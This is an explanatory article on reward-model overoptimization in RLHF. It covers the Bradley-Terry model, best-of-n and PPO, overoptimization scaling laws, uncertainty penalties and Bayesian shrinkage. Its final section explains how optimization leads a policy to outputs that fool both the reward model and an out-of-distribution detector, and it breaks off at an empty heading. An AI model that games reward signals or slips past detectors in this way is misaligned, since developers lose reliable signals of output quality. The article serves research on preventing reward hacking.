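# Optimization pressure against uncertainty penalties and out-of-distribution detectors in reward learning

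## Reward models, the policies trained on them, and penalties for uncertainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model, called the reward model, on those comparisons so that it can score any new answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. The reward model only approximates what the raters want, so this training also reinforces answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. After enough training, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the score when the reward model seems unreliable, either because an estimate of its uncertainty is high or because the answer looks unlike the data it learned from. Researchers have reached different conclusions about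 how well these penalties keep working as training continues.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. The *reference policy* is the same model before optimization. The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, and the *true reward* is the quality that score should measure. *Overoptimization* means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

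### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers y₂:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

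The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes this gap as the log odds of the preference. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the rated pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.05 if the model ranks it correctly with a gap of 3, and 3.05 if the model ranks it incorrectly with the same gap.

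The fit depends only on differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those rewards doesn't change it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this is harmless for a single reward model but invalidates comparisons between several, because their scores may differ by arbitrary constants. They add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

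Three-billion-parameter reward models in the same paper predicted about 71% of held-out human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. This is within the range of agreement between human raters, which is only 60–75% according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). A more serious limit is that held-out accuracy measures performance on the kinds of answers that raters compared, while optimization moves the policy towards other kinds.

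### Two ways to optimize a score

The simpler way is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any parameters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper to use the method, treats it as a mild form of optimization.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates. The standard objective is

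maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that the policy's answers are, on (geometric) average, 2.7 times as probable as they were before training. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. OpenAI charged this price at each token in InstructGPT, expressly to limit overoptimization.

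The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not where the reward model is wrong, so it also penalizes movement where the reward model is right and the policy should move. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the rated answers often come from a model other than the reference policy, so staying near the reference does not guarantee staying near the rated data.

Best-of-n has no KL term in its objective, but its output distribution still has a KL divergence from the reference, and the usual formula for it is

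log n − (n − 1)/n

When answers are ranked by score, the percentile u of a single draw from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1, and the percentile of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density gives log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers quoted for years as the exact KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a prompt has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is tight when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, as is usual with longer text.

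For best-of-n sampling, the bound on KL divergence is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.24 nats at n = 512. The largest n that Coste and colleagues tried, 12,500, corresponds to 8.4 nats and took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. Raising the bound by another 2.3 nats takes ten times as many samples, so best-of-n experiments seldom go much beyond 10 nats. PPO doesn't have this limit, and although most of the PPO runs in the same paper stayed below 150 nats, some went higher.

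### The curves of 2022

Practitioners had often noticed overoptimization, but measuring it takes a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, and used the labels to train and validate proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and measured the gold score at each stage.

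They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R as the gain in gold score over the reference policy, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, they found:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so under this formula no gain remains at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more gently. Its formula cannot be right very close to the origin, where the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and found that its prediction held.

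Larger proxies had smaller values of b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Raising β, the weight on the KL term, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

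One prompt in their experiments is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a description of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a large one under optimization pressure, but does not measure any remaining gap between the large model and people.

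KL divergence, measured in nats in these curves, is useful for comparing runs of one method but is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar point. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without adding optimization, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

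Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score, the b term, mostly to answers that leave the distribution on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even past the point where length helps. This diagnosis is the main argument for novelty penalties, because if unfamiliar outputs cause the harm, a function that recognizes them should be able to prevent it.

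Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. It grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy plain log M fitted nearly as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). Their theory treats true rewards as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s and gives a ceiling on the gain:

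gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the data term, more optimization cannot raise the ceiling. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data term's limit by less than 40%. Because the limit rises so slowly with more comparisons, a cheap correction to the existing reward model is attractive.

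### Noise in the ratings and gaps in the data

Any such correction needs an estimate of where the reward model is unreliable. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses the standard terms for two different reasons to be unsure of a rating. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as raters disagreeing about which joke is funnier. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce.

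Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may both give the first option in a new pair a 50% chance of being preferred. If one instead gives it 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, but the training data do not determine which prediction is right. The total variance of the predicted label is 0.25 in both cases. When the models agree, all of it is noise, but when they disagree, 0.2025 comes from the difference between them and only 0.0475 from noise.

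A penalty against overoptimization should respond to missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) rather than to noise in the ratings. Penalizing noise would push the policy away from answers merely because people differ about them, and collecting more ratings would never remove the penalty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty, notes that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model already assigns the noise to the rater's choice and treats the underlying reward as a fixed number, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) instead has each reward model output a distribution of scores to represent the noise, and uses disagreement among several such models to represent the missing knowledge.

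A single ordinary reward model gives little indication of where annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured the gap in predicted reward between paired responses, both where annotators agreed and where they disagreed. The gaps were about as large where they disagreed, even for reward models trained on every annotator's label.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The penalized objective replaces the proxy reward r(x, y) with

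r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

where u is the estimated uncertainty or novelty and λ ≥ 0 sets how much it counts. The KL term usually stays in place alongside it. Most proposals take u from one of three sources:

- **Disagreement:** u is the spread of scores that several reward models give to the same answer.
- **Feature distance:** u is the distance between the answer's internal representation in a network and the representations of familiar answers, a measure by which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that outputs exploiting the reward model stood out.
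- **Likelihood:** u is high when a language model trained on ordinary text assigns the answer a low probability.

Most authors tune λ, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives it. The derivation starts from a probability distribution over each answer's reward and lets an adversary replace it with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case, including this penalty, is −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, this equals μ − v/(2β), which is the penalized objective with variance as u and λ = 1/(2β). The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest reward considered possible as β shrinks to zero.

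The shape of the distribution matters when β is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two at −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. At β = 0.25, the exact formula gives about −0.6, while the Gaussian version gives about −1.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues also concede that the corrected reward is only as informative as the distribution that goes into it.

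That distribution comes from the same limited data as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, traces the central difficulty of RLHF to the fact that developers first estimate an objective from data and then optimize it adaptively, so the estimate has to be reliable wherever the optimizer goes. The same applies to u, because a policy trained on r − λu gains from an answer whose uncertainty is wrongly low just as it does from one whose reward is wrongly high. Tests on fixed data cannot show how much this matters. *RewardUQ* ranks its methods on a fixed set of comparisons and deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. A penalty that flags nearly every strange answer in such a set could flag far fewer after thousands of training steps that favoured the answers it missed.

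## The optimizer's curse, and what Bayesian shrinkage corrects

Even if a reward model's errors are random and average zero on every answer, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one whose error happened to be positive, so its score is too high on average. Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of options such as oil fields and research projects. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper, which also gave a Bayesian remedy that is directly relevant to uncertainty penalties.

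### Unbiased estimates, biased choice

The paper's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options, 1.54 with ten, and 3.24 with 1,000, an ordinary number for best-of-n sampling.

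Real differences between the options make the curse milder, because the chooser then picks the best option more often, and that option's estimate is unbiased. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks correctly 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation. The curse is larger than they first reported, and it shrinks more slowly as the options' true values move further apart.

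The optimizer's curse is also milder when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the chosen estimate is too high on average. If both errors always go the same way, the chosen estimate is right on average. This applies only to errors shared between options. When several reward models all overrate the same answer, that answer still scores too high relative to the others.

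The general proof takes one line. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, and the true value of k is no higher than that of m, so

estimate(k) − true(k) ≥ estimate(m) − true(m)

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and m does not depend on them. The disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore averages zero or more. This holds even if the errors are not normal or independent.

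### Why posterior means do not disappoint

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's true value instead of as the value itself. The chooser starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and a *noise model*, which describes how estimates scatter around the true values. Applying Bayes' rule to the estimates gives a *posterior* distribution for each true value, and the chooser picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

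Write D for all the data, v for an option's true value and m for its posterior mean, E[v | D]. Let k be the chosen option. The choice depends only on D, so once D is fixed, k is fixed too, and

E[v(k) | D] = m(k)

Averaging over all possible data gives E[v(k) − m(k)] = 0, so the expected disappointment is zero regardless of how many options there are or how the chooser searched among them. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) extends the argument to the quality of the choice. If another rule picks option j from the same data, the expected true value of k exceeds that of j by E[m(k) − m(j)], which is never negative because k has the highest posterior mean.

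If a reward model returned the correct posterior mean given everything informative about the true reward, the policy's expected true reward would equal its expected proxy reward after any amount of training, and the reward model would need no uncertainty penalty. This is because the policy depends only on the rated comparisons and on random draws during training that carry no information about the true reward. The expectation is over every state of the world that the prior allows, so the policy could still do badly in the actual one, but scores would not systematically exceed the true reward. The widening gap that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured is what one would expect from scores that are not posterior means.

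Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a version of this result for product experiments at Meta, where statisticians call the optimizer's curse the winner's curse. The posteriors for launched changes need no further correction if a company tests many different changes and launches those that look good, but they do need it if the company tests one change many times and analyses only the successful tests. The equivalent mistake in reward learning would be to score one answer with ten reward models and then treat the highest score as if it were the only one.

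### A hundred scored outputs

When the prior and the errors are both normal, the posterior mean has a simple form. Let the prior have mean m₀ and variance τ², and let a score s have error variance σ². Then

posterior mean = m₀ + w · (s − m₀), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is *shrinkage*: the formula pulls every score towards m₀, and pulls noisy scores further.

Suppose a policy produces a hundred outputs for one prompt, whose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores the fifty familiar outputs with an error SD of 0.5 and the fifty unfamiliar ones with an error SD of 2, so the raw scores have SDs of about 1.12 and 2.24. The largest of fifty normal draws averages 2.25 SDs above the mean, which gives the best raw scores below.

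| Best output among the | Error SD used | Raw score | w | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fifty | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar fifty | 2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar fifty, wrong SD | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Ranking by raw score favours the unfamiliar output. Shrinkage reverses the choice and doubles the true value obtained.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that accurate estimates and good choices are separate goals. Of the hundred outputs, the one with the highest true value is worth 2.5 on average. Someone who picks the unfamiliar output with the highest raw score overestimates its value by 4.0 and gets 1.5 less than the best output would have given, a shortfall called *regret*. Subtracting 4.0 from the winning score would remove the overestimate but leave the regret at 1.5, whereas shrinking the scores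 before choosing cuts the regret to 0.5. In the paper's simulations with equally noisy options, uncorrected estimates were the best guide to which option to choose, and no single correction was best for every goal.

When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage can't change the ranking. In KL-regularized training, multiplying all rewards by 0.8 is the same as raising β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, by 25%. Gao and colleagues found that raising β did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. Any benefit beyond that of a larger β has to come from knowing which outputs have noisier scores, which an uncertainty estimate or an out-of-distribution detector is supposed to identify.

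The last row of the table shows what happens when that information is wrong. The detector reports an error SD of 0.5 for the unfamiliar outputs when the true SD is 2, so the formula values the best of them at 4.0 when it is worth 1.0. Underestimating the SD has brought back the optimizer's curse. A smaller error would also put the unfamiliar output ahead, as long as the reported SD was below about 1.2.

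### Multiplying, subtracting and bounding

Most uncertainty penalties in RLHF subtract a multiple of the variance, λσ², from the score. Shrinkage also subtracts from the score, but the amount depends on the score itself. With a prior mean of zero, it subtracts a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the score, which is four fifths for the unfamiliar outputs. It therefore subtracts 4 from a score of 5 and 8 from a score of 10, while a penalty with λ = 1 subtracts 4 from both.

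A penalty tuned at one level of optimization pressure can therefore fail at another. With fifty outputs in each group, λ = 1 works well because it leaves the best familiar output with a score of 2.3 and the best unfamiliar one with 1.0. With 10,000 outputs in each group, the best raw scores are about 4.3 and 8.6. The same penalty reduces them to 4.1 and 4.6, so the unfamiliar output ranks first, although it is worth 1.7 and the familiar one 3.4. The penalty fails even though every error SD is correct, because it stays constant while the overestimate grows with the score.

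The two corrections also differ for scores below the prior mean. If an unfamiliar output scores −2, shrinkage raises the score to −0.4, because part of the bad score is probably noise, while the penalty lowers it to −6. This hardly matters in best-of-n sampling, because such an output would not be selected anyway. But in reinforcement learning every sampled output affects the update, so the penalty pushes the policy away from unfamiliar text in general.

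A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the SD instead of the variance. Ben-Haim questions where the distributions in the Bayesian remedy would come from, and arrives at a rule of this form that needs no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that could absorb the largest error, in units of its own error scale, and still reach that minimum. If the minimum is 0, the best familiar output can absorb an error of 5 SDs and the best unfamiliar one 2.5 SDs. If the minimum is 2, the figures are 1 and 1.5, so a chooser with a demanding target picks the riskier, unfamiliar output.

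Even without a prior, the rule depends on the detector for each output's error scale. If the detector reports 0.5 for both groups, the unfamiliar output wins whatever the minimum is.

### Pessimism beyond shrinkage

If a score is already a correct posterior mean, subtracting a further penalty for uncertainty cannot raise the expected true reward. Risk aversion is one reason to subtract it anyway. A very bad answer may do more harm than a very good one does good, in which case an output with a slightly lower mean and a much narrower posterior is the better choice.

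The effective reward that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derived, −β · log E[e^(−r/β)], can express this preference. It is the same formula as the *entropic risk measure* in finance, and a smaller β means greater aversion to risk. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). In the example, the posterior variance is 0.2 for familiar outputs and 0.8 for unfamiliar ones, so at β = 0.5 the two best outputs have effective rewards of 1.8 and 0.2.

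Doubt about the posterior itself is another reason, and it is the one behind the adversary in the derivation by Hahami and colleagues. The adversary's best replacement for the posterior p(r) is

Q(r) ∝ p(r) · e^(−r/β)

which moves probability from high rewards to low ones. Expanding the resulting effective reward in powers of 1/β gives

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where κ₃, the third central moment, measures how lopsided p is. The usual ways of combining several reward models' scores are all special cases of the effective reward. Taking the mean score or the lowest score corresponds to its two limits, for very large and very small β. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean keeps the first two terms of the expansion, and is exact if p is normal.

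In the formula, λ measures how much the developer distrusts the posterior, but the formula doesn't determine how much distrust is right. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the β that penalizes the policy's drift, which fixes λ at 1/(2β). They describe this as a simplification, since the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal. They also suggest that tuning λ by hand may partly compensate for uncertainty estimates that are too large or too small.

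The same paper also derives a rule with the opposite sign on the uncertainty term. It treats e^(r/β) as the probability that an output is optimal and averages this over the uncertain reward, which gives β · log E[e^(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) in the normal case. Uncertain outputs now get a bonus, because the exponential gives more weight to possible high rewards than to possible low ones. In the example, at β = 0.25, the best unfamiliar output now scores 2.6, above the familiar one at 2.4. Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine which sign to use, because the choice also depends on the goal. Hahami and colleagues prefer the pessimistic version because they aim to prevent overoptimization.

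Pessimism of this kind offers little protection when the detector is wrong. If the detector assigns an SD of 0.5 to the unfamiliar outputs, their posterior variance appears to be 0.2, the same as for familiar ones. The formula then deducts the same amount from both, so no value of β restores the right ranking.

### Wrong priors and wrong noise models

The proof that choosing by posterior mean avoids the optimizer's curse assumes that the prior is correct. With a very wide prior, posterior means are almost equal to the raw estimates, so it seems paradoxical that choosing by raw estimates is subject to the curse and choosing by posterior means is not. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* resolves this by pointing out that the proof describes a world in which true values really are spread that widely, where errors rarely change which option looks best. If the options are actually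 similar, assuming a wide prior brings the curse back. In the example, assuming that true values have an SD of 2, when it is really 1, raises the estimate for the best unfamiliar output from 1.0 to 2.5, just above the familiar one at 2.4.

One way to get a better prior is to estimate it from the scores, which hierarchical Bayesian analysis makes possible. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and one that the blogger published independently a year later use this method. The variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the error variance leaves the prior variance. But the subtraction relies on the noise model. The pooled variance of the scores is about 3.1. If the detector reports an SD of 0.5 for all hundred outputs, the estimated prior variance is about 2.9 instead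 of 1, and the best unfamiliar output gets a value of 4.6, which is worse than the 4.0 it received under the correct prior.

Shrinkage with an estimated prior can still work well in practice. In a shorter, earlier paper with the same title as the 2026 one, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) used the first run of each of 167 real experiments that Meta had run twice to predict the second. The mean absolute error (in thousandths) fell from 1.280 for the raw estimates to 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with their hybrid method, which shrinks extreme estimates less.

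The hybrid method replaces the prior variance with (s² + τ²)/4 when the prior mean is zero. As s grows, the deduction goes to zero, and Mudd and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves the strongest signals. That is reasonable for product experiments, where a few changes may have very large effects. In reward learning, training keeps producing extreme scores, and their reliability depends on whether true quality or the reward model's error has the heavier tail. In the example here, where both are normally distributed, the hybrid rule wrongly favors the best unfamiliar output, valuing it at 3.1 and the best familiar one at 2.2.

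All of these calculations treat the errors as random noise. If they are, a simple check is to choose an option with one set of estimates and judge it by a second, independent set. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this check fails when the errors are systematic. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise expected employment above the level under random assignment. The standard method, which fits a predictive model and evaluates the optimized assignment with model predictions, still estimated stable gains of about 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22–75% with similar methods.

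Their theoretical examples show how this can happen even when a model is accurate on held-out data, well calibrated and evaluated on a separate sample. Regularization, which keeps models from overfitting, is a form of shrinkage. Where data are scarce, it pulls predictions towards zero, a value chosen for convenience. If the truth in such a region is below zero, the prediction is too high, and a second model with the same regularization has the same error. The bias is small on past decisions and grows as the optimized policy moves away from them.

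A novelty penalty can be justified without risk aversion, because it can correct a prior mean that is too high. Suppose unfamiliar outputs are worth −3 on average, not 0, as they might be if most strange text is bad. The correct posterior mean for an unfamiliar output with a score of 5 is then 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−3) = −1.4, whereas shrinkage towards 0 gives 1.0. Deducting another 2.4 corrects the error. The right deduction depends on how good unfamiliar outputs actually are, which has to be measured and can change as training changes which unfamiliar outputs the policy produces.

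Any such deduction applies only to outputs the detector marks as unfamiliar. The detector will probably miss some, if only because the estimates are rough. With five reward models, Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimated variance at about 71%. Suppose, in the original example, that the detector reports the correct SD for 45 of the 50 unfamiliar outputs and 0.5 for the other five. The best of those five gets a value of 2.1 on average, about the same as the best familiar output. If the policy produces ten times as many outputs and the detector still misses one unfamiliar output in ten, the best familiar output gets 2.7 and the best of the fifty missed ones gets 4.0, although it is worth only 1.0.

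## How a policy finds outputs that fool both the reward model and the detector

In the last example, the detector missed one in ten unfamiliar outputs, no matter how many the policy produced. Training raises that share because the policy learns from penalized scores, and outputs that the detector misses keep their full scores.

A *joint failure* is a bad output that the reward model scores highly and the detector passes as familiar or certain. When the detector acts as a penalty, the last two conditions become a single one, a high penalized reward r̃ = r − λu. An output is a joint failure if it has a lower true reward but a higher penalized reward than an ordinary good answer to the same prompt. This excludes overrated outputs that the detector flags with a penalty that outweighs the overrating, and strange but good outputs that the detector misses.

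Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs is bad but overrated, and that the detector flags 99.9% of these. Then one output in a million fools both the reward model and the detector. The penalty removes the flagged outputs' advantage, so training instead favours the outputs that fool both, which now have the highest penalized reward. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes the general pattern. If a penalty P is meant to exclude a class X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that this option may be just as dangerous.

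### The optimal policy

When r̃ replaces the proxy reward in the KL-regularized objective, the best policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̃(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r̃ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

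β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Raising an output's penalized reward r̃ by β multiplies its probability, relative to other outputs, by e, or about 2.7. The detector affects this probability only through r̃, so an output that fools both the reward model and the detector gets the same multiplier as a good output with the same r̃. With the λ that Hahami and colleagues derived, lowering β eventually removes any output with a substantial estimated variance, because the penalty's effect on the exponent grows faster than the reward's. An output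 whose estimated variance is wrongly close to zero is not removed this way.

### One in a million

Let joint failures have total probability ε under the reference policy and an advantage Δ in penalized reward over everything else. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all other outputs have the same penalized reward. The joint failures' share of the optimal policy's outputs is then

ε · e^(Δ/β) / (1 − ε + ε · e^(Δ/β))

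The table uses ε = 1/1,000,000. The last column shows the results without a detector, when all the overrated outputs (one in every 1,000 outputs) keep the advantage Δ.

| Δ/β | Share of joint failures | KL divergence (nats) | Share of overrated outputs without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.0006 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 96% |
| 12 | 14% | 1.5 | 99.4% |
| 14 | 55% | 6.9 | 99.9% |
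| 16 | 90% | 12.1 | 99.99% |

If β is 0.1, the row for 14 corresponds to an advantage of 1.4. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time.

The detector helps a great deal at Δ/β = 10 and much less at 16. The log odds that an output fools both the reward model and the detector equal the log odds under the reference policy plus Δ/β. If the detector misses a fraction m of the overrated outputs, it therefore raises the Δ/β at which these joint failures become the majority by log(1/m), which is 6.9 for one miss in 1,000. Making misses ten times rarer raises it by only another 2.3.

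The KL divergence gives little warning, since at only 0.19 nats the policy already writes joint failures about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy did. The detector's measured accuracy on reference outputs gives no warning either. If the penalty exactly cancels the flagged outputs' advantage, then at Δ/β = 10 the same detector that caught 99.9% of the reference policy's overrated outputs catches only about 4% of the trained policy's.

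The same amplification occurs when a reward model has rare errors and there is no detector. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured it on trivia questions where the user had already endorsed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. They allowed only two answers per question, so they could compute the optimal policy exactly. The model's share of wrong answers rose from 3.1% to 37.7% at the equivalent of β = 0.25 in the formula above. Replacing the judge's scores with correct ones for 256 answers sampled from the original model still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those samples were correct answers whose scores needed no correction.

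In a second experiment, they trained a model to write clinical notes after improving the judge's instructions with eight labelled notes from the original model. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. Average quality, as rated by a stronger model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

### Selection and training

The formula describes the end point of training, but an optimizer must find joint failures before it can favour them. Best-of-n can select only from what the reference policy already writes, which is why the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a Monte Carlo search under that policy. With n = 12,500, the largest number Coste and colleagues tried, a joint failure that occurs on average once in a million samples has a 1.2% chance of appearing. Reaching the 55% in the table would take about 790,000 samples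 per prompt.

Simulations that reweight a fixed pool of answers have the same limit. Aouad and colleagues approximated the optimal policy by applying exponential weights to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. If one answer in a million fools both the reward model and the detector, more than 99% of such pools would contain no such answer.

Once best-of-n draws an output that fools both the reward model and the detector, it selects that output even if it scores only slightly higher than the other samples, because only the ranking matters. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

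Reinforcement learning changes how often a policy produces each output, so an output that almost never appears at the start of training can become common later. Suppose a joint failure needs three independent features, each present in one output in 100. A batch of 256 outputs has two or three examples of any one feature, but only about one batch in 3,900 has an output with all three. If each feature raises the penalized reward by itself, training makes each of them more common. By the time each appears in half of the outputs, one output in eight is a joint failure. This process depends on outputs with only one or two of the features also scoring well, so a detector that flags those outputs can prevent it even if it would miss an output with all three.

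*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) shows this kind of progress on problems that the starting model did not solve in any sample. Training first gave partial credit for each test passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising to nearly 100%. Reward models score every output on a continuous scale, so they routinely give partial credit.

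How far training reaches beyond sampling seems to vary by task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to draw pictures by writing code. By extrapolation, best-of-n from an early checkpoint would need 1 million to 100 million samples to match what training achieved in under 1,000 steps. Earlier work on mathematics put the equivalent number at 100 to 1,000. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds that on physics and mathematics problems, reinforcement learning rarely reaches solutions that the base model could not sample. Training and sampling differ in degree, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. These experiments rewarded correct solutions, and fooling a reward model and a detector may be easier than solving a physics problem.

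A policy can find these outputs without any intent to deceive. Best-of-n only sorts outputs by score, so it picks one that fools both the reward model and the detector if that output scores highest in the batch. Reinforcement learning makes sampled outputs more likely when their penalized reward is above average, whether or not the policy represents the detector.

### What would defeat the argument

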